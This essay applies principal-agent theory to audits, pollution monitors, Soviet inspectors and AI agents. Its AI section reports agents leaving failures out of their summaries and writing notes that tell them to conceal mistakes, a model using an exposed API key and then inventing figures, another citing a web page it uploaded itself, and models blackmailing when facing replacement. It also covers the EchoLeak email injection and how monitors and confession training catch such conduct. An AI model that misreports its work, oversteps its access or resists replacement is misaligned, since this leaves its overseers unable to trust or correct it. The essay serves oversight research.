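Tax authorities can check the wages people declare against reports from someone else. For *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011) studied more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers and had the authorities thoroughly audit a randomly chosen half of them. According to the working-paper version, people evaded tax on 0.3% of the income that someone else also reported to the authorities, and on 37% of the income that only they reported. Since 95% of all income was also reported by someone else, these rates imply that people evaded tax on about 2% of income overall, and that nearly nine tenths of this evasion came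 from the 5% that only they reported.

The audit condition explains much of the gap. When an employer reports the same wage, the tax office can compare the two figures on every return, so *a* and *d* are both close to 1 and a penalty only slightly larger than the gain is enough to deter cheating. NBER's *Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark* concludes that people are mostly unable to cheat rather than unwilling. However, the comparison is between kinds of income, and people who want to cheat may seek out work that pays in cash. Auditors also can't trace every cash payment, so the 37% figure could be too low.

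China's automated air-quality monitors are an example of a principal taking record-keeping away from subordinates. Local officials' promotion depended partly on meeting targets, which came to include cleaner air. Their own environmental bureaus collected and reported the readings without outside checks, so a bureau could leave out the dirtiest hours or write down a lower number. In 2012 the government began automating the stations so that readings went straight to Beijing and the public. The new system also compared readings from neighbouring stations and raised an alert if they were inconsistent.

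*Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) found that reported levels of PM10, particles up to a hundredth of a millimetre across, rose by 35% as soon as a station automated, and stayed higher. The evidence is strong because little else changed. According to their 2020 working paper, stations kept using the same equipment and methods for PM10. Satellite readings of haze over the 654 stations, in 123 cities, did not jump. The jump in reported PM10 was larger than average in the 84 cities that waited for the government's deadline. Cities that automated earlier might have hidden their past cheating by choosing a cleaner time of year.

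Of the 74 cities with good enough data to examine individually, 33 showed clear signs of underreporting. Poorer and more polluted cities underreported more. The share of a city's civil servants convicted of corruption did not reliably predict underreporting, so a government that sent its inspectors to the cities with the highest conviction rates could have missed many of the false readings.

An automatic record, such as an AI agent's action log, is of little use unless someone reads it and acts on it, as OpenAI found with the June alert about its agents' message board.

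In *Incentives Work*, Duflo, Hanna and Ryan (2012) used cameras to record teachers' attendance in Indian schools each day and made salaries depend on it. According to an earlier version, *Monitoring Works*, the cameras stamped each photograph with the date and time, and the researchers used them in 57 schools chosen at random out of 113. Teachers were absent 21% of the time in those schools and 42% in the others.

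That experiment changed the monitoring and the pay together, so a simple comparison can't separate their effects. In their 2010 draft of *Incentives Work*, Duflo, Hanna and Ryan used a model of how teachers choose between working and staying at home, and concluded that the money alone could explain the whole difference. This is weaker evidence than a third group of schools with cameras and ordinary pay would have provided. The cameras still mattered, because an employer needs a reliable record of attendance before it can pay for attendance.

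### When the problem moves

Subordinates can respond to a check by putting their effort into whatever the principal measures, or by moving their theft to something the principal doesn't measure, which is called displacement. Suppose a manager can hide 10 in the loan accounts or 8 in the expenses, but not both. If head office audits the loans closely enough, he hides 8 in the expenses instead. The loan accounts are now clean, and head office may think it has saved 10 when it has saved only 2.

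Olken found signs of this in Indonesia. The auditors looked at the accounts and the road but did not ask who had worked on it. About 30% of households had someone in a paid job on the project. In audited villages, relatives of village officials were eight percentage points more likely to get such work than in other villages, and relatives of the project's head were 14 points more likely. Officials who could no longer steal as much may have given their relatives jobs instead, or they may have wanted a better road and trusted their relatives to work hard. Olken thought favouritism more likely, partly because officials' relatives were more likely to hold the better-paid skilled jobs, but he did not consider the question settled.

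Even if hiring relatives was favouritism, the village probably gained overall, since a hired relative may still do useful work on the road. Displacement reduces the value of a check, though not necessarily to zero, and the reduction depends on how much harm the subordinate's next-best option does. In the villages with extra invitations, theft of wages fell and theft of materials may have risen slightly, though the increase was too small to be sure of.

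The Indian teachers could have turned up for the photographs and done no teaching. Duflo and Hanna (2005), in *Monitoring Works*, checked with unannounced visits and found that, when the schools were open, teachers with cameras were as likely to be teaching as those without. Absence in this version of the study fell from 42% to 22%, giving about a third more days with a teacher present. After a year, pupils' test scores were 0.17 standard deviations higher, and pupils were 40% more likely to gain admission to regular schools. Teaching may take little extra effort once a teacher has made the journey to school. It would be risky to expect the same result in jobs where turning up is easier than doing the work.

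The Danish figures show where cheating remains, but not whether people who lost the chance to hide wages began hiding other income, so they are weaker evidence of displacement. A tax authority could test for displacement when it extends third-party reporting to a new kind of income, by checking whether evasion then rises in the kinds it still can't verify.

Before automation, Chinese officials had mainly falsified readings of PM10, which determined the official pollution index more than 90% of the time. They had little to gain from understating other pollutants. Greenstone and colleagues found that when the stations switched to automatic reporting, reported nitrogen dioxide rose by only about 6% and sulphur dioxide showed no statistically significant change. Officials could still tamper with the air around the sensors. Chinese media have reported people spraying water in front of monitors,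 although the researchers thought this was probably less common than altering the figures had been.

The studies could detect displacement only where the researchers had a measure that the subordinates were not trying to improve. The Javanese officials did not know that engineers would dig up the road, and the Indian teachers did not know when a visitor would walk in. A head office could copy this by setting aside part of its audit budget for unannounced checks on things that affect nobody's bonus, and changing what it checks from year to year. If the loan accounts improve while the other things it checks get worse, the problem has probably moved. Head office has to be careful how it uses what it learns, because once it cuts bonuses over the expenses, managers will tidy those up too and look for another place to hide their losses.

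## AI agents' accounts of their own work

When an AI agent finishes a job, it usually gives the operator a short summary of what it did. This is a self-report, like a branch manager's, and an operator with thousands of runs a day will read little else. But software can also record nearly every step an agent takes, so an operator with the time and access could check the summary against that record.

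An AI agent can withhold information without having a motive in the human sense. Suppose an agent tests a program, one test fails, and the agent's summary lists only the tests that passed. This is withholding, because the failure was in the text the agent was working from. If the agent had misread the failure as a pass, the summary would be an honest mistake. The wording could be the same in both cases, so the operator needs another record to tell which happened.

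### What agents have left out

METR, one of the two organizations OpenAI asked to analyse the Hugging Face breach, keeps a collection called *Documented AI Agent Incidents*. It lists 44 cases in which AI agents acted clearly against their users' intentions. METR took 18 from its own tests of models' abilities, choosing the most interesting after a quick review. It found more than 100 solutions in those tests that it considered cheating. Another 24 cases came from public documents, which METR had an AI agent search, and companies supplied the last two anonymously. METR excluded tests designed to provoke misbehaviour.

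METR grades each incident for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task, and for deception, meaning what it did to avoid detection or conceal its actions. Each scale has four tiers, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. Twenty-five of the 44 incidents involved both. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled a user who looked more closely.

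Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model, then places each incident within its tier. Seven of the incidents involve Opus 4.7, so in those cases it is grading its own conduct. METR publishes the prompts and scores, which lets others check whether the model scores its own incidents too leniently.

None of the 44 agents effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs, and METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught them all. This is only mildly reassuring, because an agent that had erased the evidence would probably have gone undiscovered and so not be in the collection. METR says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not report. The collection also can't be used to compare developers. Of the 24 public cases, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post, which may only mean that Anthropic publishes more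 detail.

OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* in September 2026 with six reports. Engadget's *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing* describes one case, in which a model was answering routine questions about earnings in a California county. The model found an exposed API key, a kind of password for software, and used it without permission. When it still could not find the figures, it made them up and presented them as coming from a legitimate source.

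Another model had to list lakes above a certain size and cite a web page in support. It found the right lakes but had no page to cite, so it uploaded its own answer to the internet and cited that. A user who followed the link would have found a page that agreed with the answer. The farms in Ovruch did much the same with their potato receipts. In both cases, an auditor who checked only that the supporting document existed would have found nothing wrong.

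The cases that matter most for self-reports involve notes that models wrote to themselves. When a long job outgrows an agent's context window, the agent summarizes its work so far and continues from the summary. Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI details six cases of AI models exhibiting 'misaligned' behavior* reports that some models put instructions to conceal mistakes into these summaries, and that a model invented historical data without disclosing that it had done so. According to Engadget, such instructions appeared many times while OpenAI was training GPT-5.6 Sol. An unreleased model went further and wrote, in a passage The Standard quotes, "You do not answer to corporations or governments."

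An agent that withholds information from a summary of this kind can later lose access to that information itself. Suppose an agent deletes the wrong file in the first hour of a job and leaves this out of its notes. When it writes the final report in the fifth hour, it has only the notes to go on, so it doesn't know about the deletion. An operator who examined only the last hour of the run would find that the agent reported everything it had.

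### How training can produce omissions

Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a judge scores the model's answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The judge may be a person or another model, and it can only score what it detects.

Suppose a judge gives 10 points to a report of complete success, 4 to a report that admits a failed test, and 0 to a report it catches giving a false impression of success. If the judge catches one omission in five, a report that leaves out the failure averages 0.8 × 10 = 8 points, twice what the honest report gets. Training will then favour omission, although nobody asked for it. The honest report scores better only if the judge catches more than 60% of omissions. This is the same as the audit condition, except that weak auditing leaves the developer with a model that has learned to leave things out.

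OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an attempt to encourage models to admit misconduct by scoring the admission separately from the answer. OpenAI trained a version of its GPT-5 Thinking model to produce a second output, called a confession, when asked for one after its main answer. The confession lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A separate model scores the confession on those points alone. This score doesn't affect the reward for the main answer, so admitting to cheating doesn't lower that reward, and an honest admission raises the reward for the confession.

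In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model labelled its sentences "(12)" and "(18)", but the first had 11 words. In its confession, the model reported that it had not met the requirement.

The arrangement resembles the protection for pilots who report to NASA, because the judge of the main answer can still penalize a fault it finds independently. The objection to blanket immunity is therefore weaker here.

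In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases, averaged across the tests. This is a share of all cases, including those in which the model followed its instructions. An operator would rather know what share of violations go unconfessed, which depends on how common violations were. The model failed to confess 8.8% of its violations if it broke its instructions in half the cases, or 44% if it did so in a tenth of them.

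OpenAI found that almost all the misses in the model's confessions occurred when the model was confused, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because it had not realized it had made a mistake. This suggests that bad confessions come mainly from error. However, OpenAI was assessing its own method, and a model that skilfully concealed something might look confused.

Another of OpenAI's experiments provides better evidence that some omissions are learned. The researchers chose a weak judge that the model could fool. As training went on, the model's main answers scored higher with the weak judge but lower for accuracy with a stronger one. Its confessions, scored by the same weak judge, became more honest, until the model confessed in nearly 100% of the cases where it had not complied. So the model could report its faults accurately while its main answers misled the judge. OpenAI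 suggests that an honest confession is easier to write than a false story that will convince a judge.

In the case of the letter, the model noted in its reasoning before answering that its word counts might not be exact, but then labelled the sentences as if they were. It had therefore noticed the problem before it was asked to look for mistakes, though in some other cases it may have noticed its mistakes only when asked.

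Training can also reduce omissions directly. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), written with the testing organization Apollo Research, measured how often models took covert actions in controlled tests. Training cut the rate from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. Models sometimes recognize that they are being tested, so part of the improvement may come from behaving better when observed. The concealment found during GPT-5.6 Sol's training came later, so the problem persists.

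Evidence suggests that agents' reports omit failures for two reasons. Models do not recognize many of their mistakes, and they have also left out or hidden faults that were plainly visible to them. All the rates come from tests, most of them designed to provoke bad behaviour, so they don't show how often an agent doing ordinary office work leaves out a failure. An operator can rely on a summary for things that are easy to check, such as whether a file exists, but should be more careful with a claim that nothing went wrong.

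### Records of what an agent did

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes the information investigators need to determine why an agent caused harm. The most useful item is the activity log, a record of all the agent's inputs and outputs, including the user's request, the web pages and files the agent read, its written reasoning, the actions it took and their results. Investigators also need documents about how the developer built and changed the system, and details of the tools the agent used.

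Ezell and colleagues divide an agent's errors into four kinds: failing to notice something, failing to see what it means, choosing badly between possible actions, and carrying out the right action wrongly. The categories describe visible behaviour and do not assume a human-like mind. They help distinguish error from withholding when an agent reports success despite a failed test. A log in which the agent never opened the test results suggests that it failed to notice the failure, while one in which it wrote "one test fails" an hour before reporting success suggests withholding.

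EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a company's email. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made Copilot hand over confidential data without the user doing anything. Researchers reported the flaw and Microsoft fixed it. The public account doesn't show whether Copilot mistook the hidden text for a request from its user or identified it as an outsider's command and followed it anyway. To find out, an investigator would need the email as Copilot received it, the intermediate prompts, the written reasoning and the records of Microsoft's repair.

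No single party holds all of this:

| Record | What it can show | Who is likely to hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | Whether the agent had noted a problem before reporting success | Developer; the operator only if the developer shares it |
| Tool calls and their results | What the agent tried to do and what happened | Whoever runs the software that connects the model to the tools |
| Identifiers for the model version, run and account | Which agent acted, and which other runs used the same model | Developer and operator |
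| Permissions, account settings and installed software | What the agent was able to reach | Operator or individual user |
| Machine and network records | Which computer ran and what it connected to | Cloud host, if the operator rents its computers |

A cloud host's records are useful because neither the agent nor its developer writes them, but they seldom show what the agent was asked to do. To find that out, someone has to match them with the developer's and operator's logs, which is hard without shared identifiers and accurate timestamps. Ezell and colleagues want developers to keep timestamps and anonymized user and session identifiers with their logs.

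The operator also needs the logs of any sub-agents. These logs let the operator see a sub-agent's deletion even if the AI agent above it left the deletion out of a summary. Kolt asks whether a sub-agent should have to disclose information only to the AI agent that appointed it, or to the human principal as well.

Written reasoning is the most revealing of these records but also the least dependable. Ezell and colleagues note that it does not always reflect how the model reached its answer. They also cite an experiment in which penalizing a model for writing about cheating led it to hide the cheating. So although a mention of a failure is strong evidence that the agent noticed it, the lack of a mention is only weak evidence that it didn't.

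Logs should also keep the agent's work as it was before anyone corrected it. *Minimal Oversight* (Azevedo, 2026) gives an example in which an agent is right about 67% of the time and a reviewer catches 70% of its errors, so the finished work is right 90% of the time. An operator who judged the agent by the finished work would think it far better than it is, and might decide that it no longer needs a reviewer. The example comes from theory supported by simulations, but the same problem could occur at any company whose staff quietly fix an agent's mistakes.

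### What retention limits remove

Records help only if they still exist when someone needs them. Ezell and colleagues report that Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers an agreement to store nothing by default unless the law required it.

These limits protect people's privacy, since logs can contain medical questions, passwords and company secrets. But concealed failures tend to become known late. The median delay before disclosure in Manifold Security's ledger was 70 days. An operator that discovers on day 31 that its agent deleted some records may find that the developer has already deleted its log of the run, unless something prompted the developer to keep it. The rule for keeping logs longer works for violations that the developer detects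 early, which are the least likely to need investigating months later.

Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping complete logs for an initial period and extending it if an investigation is needed. For riskier work, such as financial decisions or purchases through a user's accounts, developers could keep logs longer from the start. An incident report could include a redacted log, with the full version available to investigators on request. If a customer has a zero-retention agreement with the developer, the operator's own logs may be the only ones left.

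An operator can also compare summaries with logs automatically while the logs are fresh. It could require every summary to report all deletions, failed tests and uses of a password, and have a program look for those events in each run's tool records. The Danish tax office uses employers' wage reports in a similar way. The program catches only the events on its list, and an action that is harmless alone may be harmful as part of a sequence. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused internal access to a long-running model after failures that its earlier tests had not covered. Before restoring limited access, OpenAI added monitoring of whole runs and let users see more of what the model was doing.

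### Reading 100,000 runs a day

Suppose an operator's agents complete 100,000 runs a day and conceal a failure in one run out of 10,000, or ten runs a day. If the operator's staff read a random 1% of runs, they should expect to find one concealed failure every ten days, assuming they recognize every one they see. At ten minutes a run, reading 1,000 runs a day takes 167 hours, the work of about 21 people. That is about 1,670 hours of reading for each failure found.

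The chance of seeing a failure rises only slowly as staff read more runs. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one of the day's ten failures, they would have to read about 26% of all runs, which would take more than 500 people.

As with other random audits, the sample is more useful for estimating how common the problem is. In 30 days the staff read 30,000 runs and should find about three concealed failures. If they find exactly three, the true rate is probably between 0.2 and 2.9 per 10,000 runs. Even with such a wide range, the operator would learn that it has at least hundreds of concealed failures a year and that no more than about one run in 3,000 is affected.

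Now suppose that an automated filter looks at every run first. It flags 90% of the runs with a concealed failure and wrongly flags 1% of the others. Each day it flags nine bad runs and about 1,000 sound ones. Reading the flagged runs takes about as long as reading the random sample, but the staff now find about nine failures a day instead of one every ten days. The share of false alarms makes a large difference:

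| Share of concealed failures that the filter flags | Share of sound runs wrongly flagged | Runs flagged per day | Failures found per day by reading at most 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | – | – | 0.1 |
| 90% | 0.1% | 109 | 9.0 |
| 90% | 1% | 1,009 | 8.9 |
| 90% | 5% | 5,009 | 1.8 |
| 50% | 1% | 1,005 | 5.0 |

Because concealed failures are rare, even a filter that seems accurate produces mostly false alarms. With a 1% false-alarm rate, staff read about 111 sound runs for every concealed failure, and they may start to skim. A less sensitive filter with few false alarms can be more useful than a sensitive one that flags 5% of all runs.

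The 90% detection rate is also the hardest number to establish. Each day the filter misses one failure among the nearly 99,000 runs it doesn't flag. If staff read 1,000 of those runs at random every day, they would find a missed failure about once every 99 days. It is quicker to plant known failures among the runs and count how many the filter flags. If it flags 90 out of 100, its true detection rate for failures like those is probably between 82% and 95%. The rate may be lower for failures that the agent has hidden in ways nobody thought to plant.

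OpenAI used AI models to search past ChatGPT conversations for signs that the user's mood had worsened, and then for misbehaviour by ChatGPT that might explain it. These conversations were about twice as likely to contain violations of the company's rules for how its models should behave. In the example above, doubling the rate would mean finding 0.2 failures in 1,000 flagged runs instead of 0.1. The search covered only users whose settings allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. This signal works like the complaints that McCubbins and Schwartz described, so it misses failures concealed well enough to leave the user content.

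### Does a theory made for employees fit?

Economists developed the theory of principals and subordinates for people, who want money, dislike effort and fear losing their jobs. Rauba and colleagues think it fits AI agents at least as well. Developers train models to score highly on some objective, so the theory's assumption that a subordinate is maximizing something may be more realistic for a model than for a person. Better technology won't necessarily remove the information gap, because a principal gains nothing by delegating if checking the work takes longer than doing it.

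Kolt accepts much of this diagnosis but doubts the usual remedies. An AI agent has no self-interest for a bonus to appeal to, and giving it some would create the conflict that a contract is supposed to solve. AI agents also often fail because they can't do the task, as when a customer service agent misstates the company's policy in answer to an unfamiliar question, and incentives do little to fix that. Monitoring is difficult because companies use AI agents partly for working faster or better than people, which leaves people badly placed to check them.

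Aradhyamath (2026), in *Opacity, Sycophancy, and the AI Governance Gap*, objects that the theory focuses on subordinates who depart from the principal's wishes, while training with human feedback can produce agents that agree too readily and carry out flawed instructions without pointing out the flaws. This is a real danger, but the theory accounts for it better than Aradhyamath suggests. The district secretaries in Riazan also all said yes, because their superior rewarded agreement.

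The economic models have limits that would matter even if AI agents were just like people. Most assume that the principal knows every action the subordinate could take, and few involve a subordinate more capable than the principal. Small changes in the assumptions can also change the results a great deal. A model can therefore help an operator decide how often to check for concealed deletions, but it can't reveal that the agent has found a way to do damage that nobody considered. Adding such a blind spot to the model doesn't help much, because the modeler has to specify what the principal has overlooked. Still, the Wells Fargo directors also had blind spots, and in that case the theory helped explain who had the numbers and why they didn't pass them on.

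The closest thing an AI agent has to pay is reward during training, which the confession experiment suggests can improve honesty. But a bank employee weighs a bonus each time there is something to report, whereas training changes which reports a model tends to write, and a deployed model receives no reward once its training has ended. The developer controls the reward, so an operator who wants more candid summaries can change the instructions or choose another model, but usually can't retrain the one it has.

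The threat of dismissal works less well on AI agents than on human ones. An operator can stop using a model, but this punishes the developer, who loses a customer, and it is doubtful that it deters the agent. The threat might even do harm. Rauba and colleagues cite Anthropic's experiments in which models facing replacement sometimes blackmailed officials or leaked secrets. The situations were simulated and gave the models few other ways to reach their goals, so the experiments show that such behaviour is possible, not that it is common. They are still a reason not to rely on the threat of dismissal to make agents candid.

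Reputation works better, provided that operators use it to choose agents and not to deter them. An operator can record how often each model's summaries turn out to be incomplete and give the important work to the model with the best record. This helps even if the agent doesn't care about its reputation. But the operator has to keep a separate record for each exact model version, because a developer may replace the model behind a product without changing the product's name.

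Unlike employees, AI agents can be identical copies of one model. Catching one banker with false accounts shows little about the banker at the next desk, but if one copy of a model leaves a failed test out of its summary, other copies given similar work are likely to do the same. Finding one omission therefore justifies searching every similar run, and one repair can fix all the copies. However, copies are poor benchmarks for one another. A head office notices a dishonest branch partly because the honest ones look different, whereas an omission looks normal if every copy makes it.

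Replay is the largest advantage that an AI agent's principal has over an employer. An operator can return an agent to the same point in a job 200 times, with the same failed test in front of it, and count the summaries that omit the failure. If six do, the omission rate in that situation is probably between 1% and 6%. An employer can't measure a factory director's honesty this way, because nobody can send him back to the start of August 1943 to see whether he reports the tanks honestly this time.

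To replay a run, the operator needs the exact model version, the original inputs, the connecting software and the state of every tool. These make up much of what Ezell and colleagues ask developers to preserve. A website may have changed since the original run, or the developer may have withdrawn the model. If the agent can tell that the replay is a test, the operator may only be measuring how it reports when it is being watched.

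## Duplicated reporting lines and rival inspectors

If a head office sends one inspector to each branch, it knows only what that inspector reports. If he misses a loss, or agrees to hide it, head office won't find out. Head office could send a second inspector to examine the same accounts and report separately. Economists and administrators have argued for decades about whether this duplication is a safeguard or a waste of money.

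Duplication, unlike division of labour, means that more than one inspector checks the same thing. If one inspector checks the loans and another checks the expenses, nobody catches the mistakes of either. An organization can therefore have many supervisors and still have only one person checking any given fact. At Wells Fargo, for example, the risk, audit and human resources departments each had different information about sales misconduct.

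### What a second report adds

If two reports on the same work conflict, at least one is wrong or incomplete, so head office knows where to look even if it knows nothing else about the branch. People also report differently when they know their reports may be compared. Suppose a manager gains 10 by hiding a loss and faces a penalty of 50 if head office finds out. If his deputy also writes to head office and has a 30% chance of mentioning the loss, the expected penalty is 15, so the manager does better to report it himself. The deputy's letters then keep the manager honest, even though they may contain nothing new.

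A second reporting line can also bypass an intermediary. In the earlier chain of four links, each of which passed on 80% of the bad news, 41% reached the top. A direct line from the bottom to the top would do better even if it carried only half the bad news. Together, the two would deliver about 70%, as long as they don't tend to lose the same news.

That proviso matters a great deal. Suppose each inspector catches 60% of concealed losses. If their misses are unrelated, three inspectors all miss a loss with probability 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 6.4%, so together they catch about 94%. Now suppose that 30% of the losses are invisible to all of them, perhaps because they all read the same ledgers and those losses never went into a ledger. Each inspector still catches 60% overall, but only by finding about 86% of the visible losses:

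| Inspectors | Caught if their misses are unrelated | Caught if 30% of losses are invisible to all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 84% | 69% |
| 3 | 94% | 70% |
| 5 | 99% | 70% |

When the inspectors share a blind spot, adding a fourth of the same kind helps very little. A worse inspector who uses a different method, such as telephoning customers, would raise the share of losses caught from 70% to 79%, even if he caught only 30% of each kind of loss. Head office should therefore choose a new inspector more for his method than for his skill.

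The overlap between two inspectors' findings can be used to estimate how many losses both have missed. Suppose each finds 60 losses and 36 of them are the same. The second inspector found 60% of the first one's losses, so he probably finds about 60% of all losses, which puts the total at about 100. Together they have found 84, so about 16 remain. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way. But if 30 of the 100 losses are invisible to both inspectors and each still finds 60, their lists will share about 51, and the same calculation will give a total of only 70, making the inspectors look more thorough than they are.

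More inspectors also make more false accusations. If each of three wrongly accuses an honest manager 10% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated, at least one will do so 27% of the time. If head office acts only when at least two of them agree, it will act on a false accusation about 3% of the time. But it will then catch 65% of concealed losses instead of 94%, only slightly more than one inspector catches alone.

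### Letters to the emperor

Under China's Qing dynasty (1644–1912), provincial officials conducted most of their business with Beijing through routine memorials. These went through a transmission office to the Grand Secretariat, whose staff drafted replies before the emperor saw the memorials. An official's friends in the capital could therefore read a complaint about him before the emperor did.

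From the 1690s the Kangxi emperor let a few people he trusted write to him directly. Their letters, known as palace memorials, reached him sealed, and he returned them with his comments in red ink. Two of the writers, Cao Yin and Li Xu, were bondservants of the imperial household who ran textile factories in Nanjing and Suzhou. They reported on the weather, the price of rice and the conduct of local officials.

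Jonathan Spence, in *Ts'ao Yin and the K'ang-hsi Emperor* (1966), describes how the emperor used letters from Cao and Li after a bribery scandal in the 1711 provincial examinations. The region's governor-general and one of its governors accused each other. Official investigators sided with the governor-general, but the emperor overruled them and dismissed the governor-general. How much the letters influenced that decision is unclear, but because of them he did not have to depend on the investigators.

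His successor, the Yongzheng emperor, increased the number of correspondents from about a hundred to more than a thousand. Superiors and subordinates now wrote to him separately about the same events, so he could compare their accounts. Reading their reports took up much of his day. By the middle of the eighteenth century, a new body, the Grand Council, was copying and processing the palace memorials, although the system had been designed to avoid intermediaries.

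In 1768 a rumour spread through several provinces that sorcerers were cutting off men's braids to steal their souls. Philip Kuhn's *Soulstealers* (1990) shows that provincial governors dealt with the first cases quietly and left them out of their palace memorials. The Qianlong emperor heard about the cases from another source and rebuked the governors for their silence. Officials then arrested suspects in one province after another and tortured them into confessing. When the Grand Council questioned the prisoners again, the confessions proved unreliable, and the emperor called off the hunt. The second source had revealed what the governors withheld, but the emperor's anger then led officials to send him false reports.

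### Stalin's inspectors

Belova's *Economic Crime and Punishment* describes the many agencies that checked whether Soviet managers were fulfilling the plan, including the party, military inspectors and the planning agency. In 1934 the leadership split its main control agency into one commission for the state and another for the party. Most managers belonged to the party, so they had to answer to both.

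The party already had local control commissions, but regional bosses had come to choose their members. The new Party Control Commission sent inspectors from Moscow who answered only to Moscow. *Pragmatists and Puritans* (Getty 1997) contrasts the inspector in the Smolensk region, Leonid Paparde, with the regional boss, Ivan Rumiantsev. Moscow judged Rumiantsev by his flax harvest and industrial output, and cared little how he achieved them. It judged Paparde by how many investigations he opened and how many people he got expelled from the party. This gave Rumiantsev reason to overlook violations and Paparde reason to see them everywhere. Two reports with opposite biases can be more useful than two with the same bias, because anything both men agree on is probably true.

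The arrangement sometimes worked. In 1935 the regional boss in Saratov, A. I. Krinitskii, ignored the inspector's complaint that he was expelling too many party members, so the inspector wrote to Moscow, which sent a senior official to investigate. The official found, among other things, that Krinitskii had dismissed 26 of his 37 district secretaries without consulting the party's Central Committee. Without the inspector, Moscow would have had to rely on Krinitskii's account.

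Krinitskii objected that the inspectors had become a "second center" of power. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but he was right that they had power of their own, because they could issue binding orders as well as send reports. One inspector conceded that such orders could cut across the existing chains of command in the economy. Markevich's *How Much Control is Enough?* identifies this risk of a "chaos of orders" from parallel centres of power as one consideration that shaped Stalin's system of control. Another was the risk that inspectors might be loyal to somebody else, which was a reason to have several agencies. But each extra agency with the power to intervene made it harder for a manager to know whom to obey.

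A principal can avoid some of this by having more than one body report but only one give orders. But inspectors who can only report are easy to obstruct. Getty records that one regional committee delayed or banned publication of the inspectors' decisions. In Odessa an inspector criticized the regional committee at its own meeting, then came back from holiday to find that the minutes mentioned neither his speech nor his presence. After a few months of such quarrels, the head of the Party Control Commission forbade inspectors to publish their findings without the approval of the party committee concerned, though they could still write to Moscow, which mattered more than publishing.

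Another difficulty was that inspectors could nearly always find something wrong. Belova describes an honest factory director whose official supplies fail to arrive. To meet his plan, he has to pay illegal fixers, barter his products and hide the cost in his accounts. A dishonest director does much the same and keeps some of the money. Two inspectors might both report violations at both factories without helping Moscow tell which director was honest. Complaints would not have helped much either, because both sides of an illegal exchange wanted to keep trading.

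The inspectors also checked the other enforcers. In the Kuibyshev region, the Party Control Commission dismissed 70 of 120 judges. Most of the judges may have been incompetent or corrupt, or the commission may have been overreaching. Belova notes that the commission's officials had only a vague idea of what was legal. When one supervisor condemns another, the principal needs independent evidence to know which to believe.

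According to Getty, the leadership had essentially discarded the commission as an inspection agency by 1938. Stalin had more than once kept his control agencies small to save money. Inspection expanded under his successors, and *Institutional Change in the 1970s* puts the number of Soviet public inspectors by that decade at 9.5 million.

### Rival security services

Some rulers duplicate their security services because they fear them. A dictator with one secret police force depends on it for information, and perhaps for his life, but if he has three, each can warn him about the other two.

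Sheena Greitens argues in *Dictators and Their Secret Police* (2016) that this protection weakens intelligence about everyone else. Services that compete for the ruler's favour hoard what they know, so nobody combines a report from one service's informer with a letter intercepted by another. Because the services can't tell who is dangerous, they arrest and kill more widely. On Taiwan, Chiang Kai-shek's government brought its competing services under unified control in the 1950s, and Greitens finds that the government's violence then declined and became better targeted. That fits her argument, although by then the government had also broken up much of the communist underground and had fewer opponents to pursue.

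Rivalry does not reliably protect the ruler either. In South Korea, the director of the intelligence agency and the chief of the presidential guard competed for influence over President Park Chung-hee. On 26 October 1979, the director shot Park and the guard chief dead at dinner. He said at his trial that he had acted for democracy.

A principal who wants to compare inspectors' reports needs the inspectors to work separately, but finding a pattern in scattered clues requires them to share what they know. The principal can do both by having inspectors submit their own findings before they see one another's. Dictators who fear a conspiracy often can't allow inspectors to share their findings.

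### Does redundancy make an organization safer?

The political scientist Martin Landau made the classic case for duplication in *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969). Reformers of public administration wanted to remove every overlap between agencies. Landau replied that engineers deliberately add spare parts to make a system more reliable than any of its components. If a car has two independent braking circuits and each fails one time in ten, both fail together one time in a hundred. An agency with no overlap depends on every part working.

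Landau's brakes work independently of each other, but an inspector who knows that somebody else is checking may decide not to bother. Suppose investigating a case costs an agency 4, finds a concealed failure 60% of the time, and the agency values having the failure found at 10, whoever finds it. A single agency will investigate, because 0.6 × 10 is more than 4. If a second agency is certain to investigate, the first one's work raises the chance of discovery only from 60% to 84%. The first agency will not investigate, because that increase is worth only 2.4 to it.

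If the two agencies can't agree on who should do the work, each has to guess. The guessing settles down when each investigates about 56% of cases, since neither can then gain by doing more or less. The chance that somebody finds the failure is then

1 − (1 − 0.6 × 0.56)² ≈ 56%,

which is lower than the 60% that one agency achieved alone. With three agencies it falls to 46%. The principal is paying for three and getting less than one.

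Michael Ting modelled this kind of free-riding in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (2003). He found that duplication helps a principal when none of its agencies share its goals. It helps less if even one does, because that agency would have done the job alone and may now leave it to the others. A principal can reward only the agency that finds a failure. That removes the reason to free-ride, but it encourages the hoarding that Greitens describes.

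Scott Sagan's *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) argues that extra guards can make nuclear facilities less secure. His reasons include free-riding and the risk that a single cause can defeat several safeguards at once. The managers who approved the launch of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 took some comfort from a second rubber seal behind the first, but the cold had stiffened both.

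Each extra guard is also another person who might help a thief. If each guard has a 1% chance of being willing to help, the chance that at least one is willing is 5% with five guards and 26% with thirty. How much this matters depends on what one guard can do alone. A single guard can leak a secret but can't open a vault that needs a second guard's key.

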